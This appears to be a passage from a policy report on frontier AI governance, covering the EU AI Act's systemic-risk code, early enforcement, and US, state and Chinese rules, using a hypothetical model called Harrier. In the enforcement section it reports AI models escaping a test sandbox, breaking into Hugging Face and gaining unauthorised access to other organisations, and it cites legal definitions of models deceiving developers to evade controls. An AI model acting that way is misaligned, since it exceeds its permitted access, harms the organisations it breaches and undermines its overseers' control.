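The Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 55, these developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

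The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common estimate uses the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside a model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which three institutes tested together in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about

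6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

operations, nearly four times the limit. Officials can apply this limit without testing anything, so it avoids disputes about elicitation, but it also ignores what a model can actually do. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the limit within a few years, and suggested raising it or taking capabilities into account.

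### The steps in the code

The code's chapter on systemic risk, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains ten commitments. Together they take a developer through a cycle:

1. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
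2. It decides how to tell whether each risk is acceptable, and writes its criteria into a safety framework that it sends to the AI Office.
3. It evaluates the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It brings in outside evaluators, unless an exception applies.
5. It reports to the AI Office on why the risks are acceptable, normally by the day it puts the model on the market. If they are not acceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead.
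6. It reviews its framework at least once a year. For its most capable models it also updates the report every six months, unless the model has not changed or a stronger one is about to replace it.

Signatories must also report serious incidents. They have two days after learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

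### What a developer decides about cyberattacks

A signatory must include cyberattacks in its risk assessment, but it makes most of the choices that determine the result. It writes the scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to break into hospitals. It picks the tests, which must be at least "state of the art", and decides how to express the risk. A score such as "moderate" is enough, though the signatory can also estimate the probability of an attack and the damage in euros.

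The developer also sets the thresholds, which the code calls systemic risk tiers. For cyberattacks, the tiers must be measurable and defined by capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Suppose one developer sets its next tier at a time horizon of eight hours on cyber tasks, and another sets it at completing a simulated attack on a company network in half of all attempts. Both tiers could satisfy the code, but one developer's model could reach its tier and need stronger safeguards while the other's equally dangerous model stayed below its own.

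Each developer must add a safety margin to allow for mistakes such as weak elicitation and for later improvements to the model. For instance, if the first developer expected better tools to double the model's time horizon after release, it could treat a model with a measured horizon of four hours as having reached the eight-hour tier. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not set its size.

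In return for this freedom, developers must describe in their report how they elicited the model's abilities and scored the tests, and compare the risks with and without safeguards. A company that gave its model a small token budget would have to disclose this, and the AI Office could ask why.

Developers choose their outside evaluators too, under somewhat tighter rules. The evaluators must not depend on the developer financially or operationally. After release, the developer must normally give an "adequate number" of them free access to the model's strongest version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, which shows what an attacker might achieve by getting around them. The developer cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can usually delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. But it writes the selection criteria, so it still has some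 control over who evaluates its model.

### Who wrote the code and who signed it

Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). They led four working groups and revised their drafts over nine months, taking comments from developers, civil society and other specialists. Jackson (2025) reports in *Europe's New AI Rulebook* that the Commission had planned to publish the code on 2 May 2025 but did so on 10 July. This left developers little more than three weeks before their legal duties began.

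Kroet (2025) counts 26 companies among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The European Commission now lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. Many of these companies do not make frontier models, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much of the frontier the code covers.

Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricted innovation. According to TechInformed, Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach". xAI accepted that chapter although its tests are the most demanding in the code. TechInformed also notes that no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories.

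The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that do not sign the code must show compliance with the Act by other means, while signatories benefit from "increased trust". This is a mild penalty default, since a company outside the code faces more legal uncertainty and probably more questions. Meta, which did not sign, evidently found this tolerable. The stronger threat, of fines or removal from the market, comes from the Act and applies whether or not a company has signed.

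The safety chapter requires developers to revise their documents often but sets no date for its own revision. Its chairs asked the Commission for regular reviews, for example every two years, and for emergency updates in exceptional cases. A two-year cycle would put the first review in mid-2027, but by December 2026 there was no sign that the Commission had adopted a timetable. The ozone treaty, by contrast, sets a timetable for reassessing its controls.

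### Whether anyone compares the reports

The AI Office can compare signatories' reports because it receives all of them. Developers cannot easily do this because they see only the summaries that others publish. The code mentions the advantages of sharing evaluation methods, but none of its commitments requires developers to review one another's work. By December 2026, there was no public sign that the AI Office had systematically compared developers' results.

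The code lets a developer do less testing on a new model if it is no riskier than a "safe reference model". But the developer must know the reference model in detail, which usually means having made it. A company can therefore show that its new model is as safe as its last one without anyone checking whether the last one was as safe as a competitor's.

This is a weakness because the code relies on best practice, which it defines as the current methods that developers accept as best. A company can hardly know what its competitors accept if it can't see how they test. The water experts had the same problem until they pooled their data.

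The reports contain some of the material for a comparison, including at least five random examples from each relevant evaluation. Five is very few. If a faulty test environment ruined one run in ten, the chance that five random examples would all miss the fault is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The AI Office can ask for more examples, but it needs enough skilled staff to read them. In November 2026, three campaign groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

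Developers could still learn from outsiders through the AI Office. When they identify risks, they must consider relevant information from the office, its scientific advisers and other bodies it endorses for the purpose. The code gives the Network, under its old name, as an example of such a body. Every signatory could therefore have to consider a weakness that the institutes found in a joint test.

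### Why a regulatory sandbox is something else

The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, which are easy to confuse with experimentalist governance. In a sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's close supervision, often with temporary relief from some rules. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one in 2016, and the idea spread to more than 70 jurisdictions, according to Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*. They describe the AI Act as the first law to require EU member states to set up sandboxes.

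A sandbox tests a product, whereas experimentalist governance tests rules and methods by comparing their results. A company that takes a tool for screening job applicants into a Spanish sandbox may learn how to make it comply with the law, but regulators in Poland learn nothing unless someone passes the results on and compares them with results from elsewhere. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues similarly argue that evidence from one company is too little to change the law until other bodies collect it. National officials did exchange experiences of sandboxes at an EU meeting in November 2026, which is closer to peer review than anything that happens inside a sandbox.

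Programmers also use "sandbox" to mean an isolated environment where software can run without affecting anything outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one.

### The first four months of enforcement

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Until then, the AI Office had relied on "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which the Commission still calls its first choice. The Commission can now also demand information, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

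The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some of the leading developers how they prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. The office also questioned more than thirty companies about copyright.

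OpenAI and Anthropic then became the first hard cases. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The office asked, among other things, how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response.

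On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open formal proceedings that month or in January. It had not announced a fine under these rules, and there was no public sign that it had used its power to evaluate a model itself.

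The two companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code partly supports the Commission, since signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development. But a voluntary code can't extend the law it interprets. If the companies are right, the AI Office will have little authority over some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

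Staffing is another limit. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more staff. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office, but they also work elsewhere, mostly in universities.

The new powers may make the dialogues less frank, just as the threat of listing can make FATF's evaluations less frank. To counter this, the code states that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that may do little to reassure a company's lawyers.

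### Crum's case against the Brussels effect

EU rules often spread to countries that have no duty to follow them, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". Sometimes other governments copy a law, as California and Brazil partly did with the EU's data protection rules. Sometimes companies apply the EU's rules everywhere because making separate products for different markets would cost more. This second route works best if companies can't afford to leave the European market and can't easily make a separate version for it.

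*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Ben Crum, 2025) argues that the AI Act's influence abroad will look more like experimentalist governance than a Brussels effect. Governments share broad goals, such as safety and innovation, but none knows the best way to reach them, so they will watch one another and adopt what works. The EU will learn from other governments as well as influence them.

Crum argues that AI's dangers are more uncertain than those of earlier digital products, and that companies want some regulation because it helps customers trust them. Crum also expects the market to stay fragmented, since users can switch models and developers can adapt applications to each country.

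The EU AI Act mostly prescribes procedures and leaves the standards to be set later. It also contains two competing strategies, with national authorities supervising high-risk uses such as recruitment and the AI Office supervising general-purpose models centrally. Crum thinks other governments are unlikely to copy a law that leaves so much open.

Crum made this prediction a year before enforcement began, and governments have so far mostly acted in line with it. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China and all the EU's members backed a statement that echoed many of the Act's concerns but did not name it as a major inspiration. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. Some American states have since required developers to publish safety frameworks, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had written their own before the code existed, so the laws' resemblance to the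 code doesn't prove that the states copied the EU. In late 2026 the EU was still seeking global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, which suggests that it did not expect its law to spread on its own.

Crum's argument is weaker for the companies that make frontier models. The market for applications may be fragmented, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, and their safety work is hard to divide by country. If OpenAI and Anthropic isolate their tests better because of the AI Office's questions, people outside Europe will benefit too. There is also some evidence that the code influences practice. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, based its template for a safety framework primarily on the code's safety chapter. It also drew on a study of developers' existing policies, so companies have influenced regulators as well as the reverse.

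American pressure has not stopped the EU from enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. Crum noted in 2025 that the Commission was considering a pause, under pressure from Washington and from European companies and politicians. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), but it kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. The postponement is poor evidence of American influence, because the technical standards for high-risk uses were not ready. President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" in 2026, but that was over a fine on Google under a different law. A large fine on an American AI developer would test the Commission's resolve more severely.

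Crum also defines experimentalist governance more loosely than de Búrca and her co-authors do. For Crum, it is enough that governments watch one another and copy selectively, whereas the stricter definition requires them to report their results and answer questions about them. The AI Act creates no such duty between the EU and other countries. The AI Office does not have to defend the code's methods to Japan or Canada, and those countries do not have to explain to the AI Office why they test differently.

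## How the same evaluation result counts in different legal systems

The AI Act attaches duties to test results, but outside the EU the same result can lead to a lawsuit, a secret government order or nothing. Suppose an American company plans to release a model called Harrier in January 2027. In December 2026 an outside evaluator reports that Harrier has a cyber time horizon of nine hours with 50 million tokens. The company's published safety framework promises extra safeguards before the release of any model above a threshold of eight hours.

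### Europe and Britain

If the company has signed the EU's code, it must treat Harrier as having reached a risk tier, add the safeguards and explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission could fine the company for breaching the Act, and it could contest the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

Britain has no equivalent duty. AISI tests models by agreement with developers, and no statute lets it demand a model or stop a release. It could report the nine-hour result to the company and to ministers, but the company could release Harrier anyway. A court would have little to review, since AISI's finding changes nobody's legal position.

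### Voluntary review in Washington

Federal review in the United States is also formally voluntary. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing.

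However, a company can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, and the government may not tell it the result, as Breaking Defense (2026) points out. Harrier could be above the company's public threshold and below the NSA's secret one, or the reverse, without the company knowing. CAISI also tests models under separate agreements, and developers may give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

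Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a secret letter telling it to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Two cases don't establish a settled procedure, but they would give Harrier's developer good reason to treat a government request as an order.

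The company could not predict when such a request would come. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the action against Anthropic apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak and was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The government might therefore ignore Harrier's nine-hour result but ban another model over a less important finding.

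Courts may not accept this use of export controls. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one rule Commerce cited covers military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the letter covered all foreign nationals. Commerce would probably have to argue that answering a user's prompt "releases" the technology, even though the user never sees the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges that reading. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any mandatory permit system that no statute authorized.

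In September, six companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". They promised internal controls and an independent auditor (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If Harrier's developer had signed, its auditor might examine the nine-hour result, but the auditor's opinion would have no legal force.

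### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with at least 10²⁶ operations. Suppose Harrier's developer meets both conditions. It must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and, before each new release, a report summarising its assessment of the model. The law imposes no fixed testing regime, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

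The eight-hour threshold has legal force in California because the company wrote it into that framework. If the company released Harrier without the promised safeguards, the state's Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million per violation. A company that had promised only to "consider" safeguards would face less legal risk, so the law gives companies a reason to write vague thresholds.

The result would not trigger the 15-day deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident", or the 24-hour deadline that applies when harm is imminent. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares a draft federal law with California's and New York's laws, explains that the state definitions generally require actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. California excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

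California's definition of catastrophic risk also affects which tests are relevant. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight and could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A test of how much Harrier helps a human criminal therefore measures a risk that the EU's code covers but California's definition does not. Harrier's nine-hour result came from a test of the model working alone, which fits the definition better but does not show how much damage the model could do.

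New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also sets a 72-hour limit, and developers must report to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers are unlikely to build separate models for each state.

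Illinois goes further and requires annual audits by independent third parties. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification. The law takes effect in 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin only in January 2028, when Harrier would be a year old and probably out of date.

An audit might also establish less than its name suggests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. At that level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible. An Illinois auditor could check that the company had recorded the nine-hour result and acted on it, but could not be sure that the company had disclosed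 every other result.

### China's filing system

Suppose the company also wanted to offer Harrier to the Chinese public. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a provider whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. If a provider breaks the rules, the authorities can order it to suspend its service, and the provider can ask for an administrative review or sue under general administrative law.

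A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out what to assess. It is formally voluntary, but providers use it to prepare their filings. It requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of them about illegal or politically unacceptable content. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions that it should refuse. This standard is more precise than anything in the EU's code or SB 53, but it mainly concerns the content of answers, so a nine-hour cyber horizon would not affect whether a model meets it.

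Some Chinese specialists want evaluations closer to those in Europe and the United States. Researchers in Beijing wrote the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with contributions from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release and setting thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also calls for "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". The report is evidence of expert opinion rather than of a coming rule, because it does not represent any government's position.

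### The seven systems side by side

| System | Who can require a test | Evaluators' access | Does the result bind? | Who must hear, and when | What stays secret | Penalty and court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The Act obliges the developer to test; the Commission can also test | Strongest version and the one with fewest safeguards, under the code | Yes, through the developer's own tiers | AI Office, normally by release; the most urgent incidents within 2 days | Most of the developer's report | Fines up to 3% of turnover; EU Court of Justice |
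| UK | Nobody | Whatever the developer agrees to | No | Nobody, by law | Whatever the developer and AISI agree to withhold | None for the result itself |
| US federal | Nobody formally, but the NSA can assess a model without its developer's consent | Up to 30 days under the order; models with reduced safeguards under CAISI's agreements | Formally no, but officials have restricted models | No statutory deadline | The NSA's benchmark and threshold, and the review framework | Export-control penalties if Commerce restricts the model; federal courts |
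| California | The developer, under its own framework | Whatever the developer agrees to | Yes, if the framework promises action | Public, by release; incidents to the state within 15 days | Incident reports and redacted passages | Up to $1 million per violation, through a civil suit |
| New York (from 2027) | The developer, under its own framework | Whatever the developer agrees to | Yes, if the framework promises action | Public, by release; incidents to the state within 72 hours | Redacted passages | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
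| Illinois (audits from 2028) | The law requires an independent audit | The law sets the auditor's access | Yes, if the framework promises action | Public, by release; incidents to the state within 72 hours | Redacted passages | Civil penalties, higher for repeat violations |
| China | The regulator, before a public launch | The provider tests its own service; the regulator can check it | Yes for content; a cyber horizon has no set place | Regulator, before launch | The provider's assessment | Suspension of the service; administrative review or lawsuit |

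### Three proposals in Congress

Congress could change the American rows of this table, but by early December 2026 it had passed none of the three main bills. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

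Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the company would need approval before releasing Harrier. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have a nine-hour result but no statutory standard to compare it with. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test Harrier before the company used it internally, and the model would have to meet government standards. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

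A duty to test also requires enough staff to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one proposed scheme's release requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the capacity to keep up with new models. A licence might also face a constitutional problem. If courts treat a model or its output as protected speech, the government would need to provide clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and a classified threshold would make that difficult.

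### What each kind of law needs from a test

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues contrast the EU, which imposes duties before release, with China, which makes targeted interventions, and the United States, which relies on sector rules, voluntary standards and liability after harm. That description no longer fits the United States well, because federal officials have held back models and three states have passed disclosure laws. A country can have several kinds of law at once, and each requires something different from Harrier's evaluator.

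A regulator that must decide before release needs a threshold, together with a rule for handling uncertainty. Suppose the evaluator's 95 percent confidence interval for Harrier runs from 6 to 13.5 hours. If errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the standard error is ln(1.5) ÷ 1.96, or 0.207. With no other information about the model, the chance that its true horizon exceeds eight hours is about

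Φ((ln 9 − ln 8) ÷ 0.207) ≈ 0.72

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A cautious regulator would act on a 72 percent chance. One that had to be 95 percent sure before imposing a duty could not. Two governments could therefore share the method, the result and the threshold, and still disagree about whether Harrier had crossed it.

Disclosure laws depend on outside readers, who can learn little from a result of "nine hours" unless they know the token budget, the kinds of task and the scoring rule. The evaluator has to explain all this without publishing the tasks, because later models could be trained on them. California lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents, but they must describe and justify what they removed.

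In an ordinary civil lawsuit, the 72 percent chance would be enough to prove that Harrier exceeded eight hours, because the claimant only has to show that a fact is more likely true than not. To win, a hospital that suffered a cyberattack would also have to show that the attackers used Harrier and that the missing safeguards made a difference. The test result would be more useful for proving that the company knew of the danger.

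The hospital's expert would also have to defend the test. American federal courts consider whether anyone has tested and reviewed an expert's method, how often it gives wrong answers and whether specialists accept it. New York and Illinois courts put most weight on general acceptance when a scientific method is new. Guidance agreed on by ten governments would help the expert, but the Network's first document does not cover agents, and Harrier was tested as one.

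In China, even an excellent test from a foreign institute has no formal standing until the authorities adopt it as a standard or use it in filings. The EU has a milder requirement. Technical standards for high-risk AI give companies a legal presumption of compliance only once the Commission has accepted them. Official endorsement gives a test more authority but also makes it slower to change, and the trend in the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete suggests that a test can become too easy within months.

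### Agreeing on a method and accepting a result

One well-designed test could be used under all these laws. It would need complete logs, a stated error rate, a method that the evaluator can publish, and a form that standards bodies could adopt. Governments can agree on most of this without changing their laws, and the Network's members have already begun to do so.

Mutual recognition requires much more of governments. For a British result to satisfy a duty in California, the state's legislators would have to let AISI's finding replace an assessment that their own law requires. If AISI wrongly cleared Harrier and criminals then used it to attack a Californian hospital, state officials would have to answer for a test they had neither run nor supervised, a risk they don't take by agreeing that evaluators should keep logs.

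Since 1981, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development have accepted chemical safety data from one another's laboratories, provided the laboratory followed agreed test guidelines and principles of good practice. Each government still decides whether the chemical is too dangerous. Similarly, the AI Office could accept CAISI's data on Harrier and apply its own threshold. However, AI data would go out of date faster because a developer can change a model or its safeguards after the test, while a chemical stays the same.

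American legislators have come closer to recognising other governments' rules than to recognising their evaluation results. SB 53 lets California accept federal incident-reporting rules that are at least equivalent to its own. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed that a developer with a similar safety protocol would count as meeting some of the state's requirements if it agreed to be bound by the EU code's safety requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Either arrangement could spare a company duplicate paperwork, but neither would let a foreign institute's finding about Harrier settle a legal question.

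### What other governments cannot see

A government that wants to rely on someone else's result will usually ask for the evidence behind it, and trade secrets are the first obstacle to getting it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. A foreign testing institute may not be one of the company's regulators, so it might see only what the public sees.

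State law can restrict sharing too. The California Legislature exempted incident reports and assessments of internal use from the state's public records law. Officials may share such reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients. When sharing the reports, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

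National security restricts the evidence even more. The White House finished the framework for its voluntary reviews in August 2026 but disclosed the details only to selected companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A lawsuit by Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records in September, but they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In October it was still unclear whether the framework stopped companies from sharing their models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If it does, AISI could not even repeat the test on Harrier before release.

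Governments have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A transcript of Harrier completing a nine-hour attack could serve as instructions for criminals. Few countries have built channels for sharing such material safely. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

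Without the transcripts, a second institute can't tell whether a surprising score comes from the model or from a fault in the test. In 2024, when Singapore's score on a mathematics benchmark was more than five points below its partners' scores, the three institutes found the cause by reading one another's code and logs. They could do this because they were testing an open-weight model on public questions, and nobody had classified the results.

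## Why some of the older regimes worked and others failed

The older regimes also had to work across different legal systems, with members who had reasons to hide things, and some managed this far better than others.

| | Ozone | Water | Employment | Timber | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of goal | High: cut listed substances by set dates | Vague at first, then numerical class boundaries | Clear employment targets, loose guidelines | Clear in each country until the EU added a deforestation test | Broad Recommendations, with eleven outcomes added later |
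| Comparability of measures | High: tonnes of the same gases | High for aligned methods, lower for overall results | Common statistics that could not isolate the effect of policy | Low: each country defines legality | Common method, but normally one team per country |
| Independent detection | Strong where stations exist | Weak: governments monitor their own waters | Partial: statistics showed jobs, not what the plans had changed | Partial: auditors and, in most countries, civil society monitors | Outside assessors, but laundering is hard to observe |
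| Cost of refusal | High: no trade in controlled substances with most non-parties | Slow court action and wide exemptions | Almost none | Mild: more checks for importers | Public listing, which hardly threatens the strongest members |
| Help for weaker members | Essentially all compliance costs, plus later deadlines | Later deadlines, but many measures lacked funds | Advice from peers | EU aid | Time to carry out an agreed plan |
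| Revision cycle | Four years at most | Five or six years for boundaries | One year, later three | No fixed cycle | About ten years between methods |
| Result | 99.5 percent of controlled substances phased out | 230 methods compared, but little change in the water | Target missed, some influence on national policy | Two of ten countries issue licences | Better laws, weak results in most countries |

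The ozone regime has a favourable entry in almost every row, so it is a poor guide to which row mattered. Comparisons within a regime are more useful, because the institutions stay the same while something else changes. Under the Montreal Protocol, several large electronics companies gave up a CFC solvent before the deadline, while American growers kept using methyl bromide for years after theirs. Under the Water Framework Directive, some governments moved their class boundaries but left most of their rivers in much the same condition. FATF got Monaco to complete an action plan but could not get the United States to keep its ownership reports. In each comparison, experts or reviewers did similar work in both cases. The results varied with the cost of the change and with whether those who had to pay for it could refuse.

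Frequent revision mattered less than the theory suggests. The employment strategy began with a yearly revision cycle, the shortest of the five, but governments could still carry on as before. Financial help was not enough by itself either. Ghana had EU aid and still took almost sixteen years to issue a licence. The ozone fund covered nearly all compliance costs, but it also monitored the results.

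Some features work badly together. When a serious penalty depends on things that assessors can easily count, governments are encouraged to produce those things. Good measurement achieves little if a government can accept a bad result and do nothing. The timber agreements combined a demanding system with a reward that came only at the end, so a government could sign, begin the work and stall without losing anything it already had.

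### Five recurring failures and their early signs

The employment strategy produced reports that had no consequences. The early sign was that governments could fill their national plans with measures they had already begun. A reader could have spotted these measures by comparing the plans with existing laws and programmes, without waiting to see whether employment rose.

The main weakness of the anti-money-laundering regime is that countries can comply formally but not effectively. FATF's ratings made this obvious only after 2013, but by 2011 FATF knew that most countries were exempting businesses as low-risk with little or no evidence. The standard allowed such exemptions, but these countries had skipped the analysis needed to justify them.

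In the water regime, measurement was sound but led to too little action. The early sign was river plans that left out costs, funding or the necessary cuts in nutrient pollution. These gaps were visible as soon as a plan arrived, years before anyone could expect fish to recover.

A powerful member can also abandon a shared commitment without leaving the organisation. The United States did this when it stopped requiring American companies to report their owners. There had been a warning sign, since it had already had FATF's lowest rating on the subject for years without obvious consequences. In the timber regime, the powerful party was the EU, which added its deforestation test before Ghana had issued any licences.

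Finally, peers may avoid criticizing one another, as they did in the employment meetings. Casey and Gold's study had made this problem known by 2005. A rule that lets members choose what their peers see, as the hosts of those meetings could, is an especially useful warning sign because it is visible before the first meeting.

These signs can also mislead. A delay is less worrying when the participants can name what is causing it and outsiders can check whether that obstacle is shrinking. The parties to the Montreal Protocol granted exemptions for asthma inhalers for almost twenty years, which could have looked like governments doing one another favours, but the ozone committee could identify which patients still lacked a substitute. Ghana still had no licences fourteen years after its agreement took effect, and Liberia had none after twelve, but Ghana and the EU had a list of the remaining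 steps.

### Börzel's challenge

A sceptic could explain most of the record so far without experimentalism, by arguing that governments changed when change was easy or when someone forced them, and that peer review mattered little. *Regulation & Governance* published a version of this dispute in 2012, in a symposium on a book about the EU that Sabel and Zeitlin had edited. Eckert and Börzel (2012), in *Experimentalist governance*, introduced the symposium as a discussion of what the concept adds and whether the evidence supports it.

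In *Experimentalist governance in the EU: The emperor's new clothes?* (2012), the political scientist Tanja Börzel asks how far experimentalist governance differs from existing concepts, how common it is in practice, how it affects policy, and whether it makes the EU more or less democratic.

*European Governance* (Börzel, 2007), an earlier paper, makes the reasons for doubt clearer. It distinguishes three ways to coordinate political actors. In a hierarchy, some must obey others. In a competition, they try to outperform one another on set criteria. In a negotiation, they have to agree, either by bargaining over fixed interests or by persuading one another to see their interests differently. In real systems, one form operates inside another. EU governments mostly negotiate, but they do so in a "shadow of hierarchy", because the Commission can take them to the EU's Court of Justice and national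 courts have to apply that court's rulings.

On this scheme, peer review is persuasion within a negotiation. The Open Method of Coordination, which the employment strategy used, is a form of competition, and Börzel classifies it that way. If these older categories cover everything that happens in an experimentalist regime, the term "experimentalist" adds little. If governments cooperate because a court can step in when talks fail, their success is evidence that hierarchy works.

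Sabel and Zeitlin replied in the same issue. *Is experimentalist governance self-limiting or self-reinforcing?* (Rangoni and Zeitlin, 2021) restates an important part of their reply, that the threat serves a different purpose in a penalty default than in a shadow of hierarchy. In a shadow of hierarchy, the authority can take a task back and do it itself if those it trusted misuse their freedom. A penalty default doesn't require this ability, because it leaves the parties to find the solution themselves.

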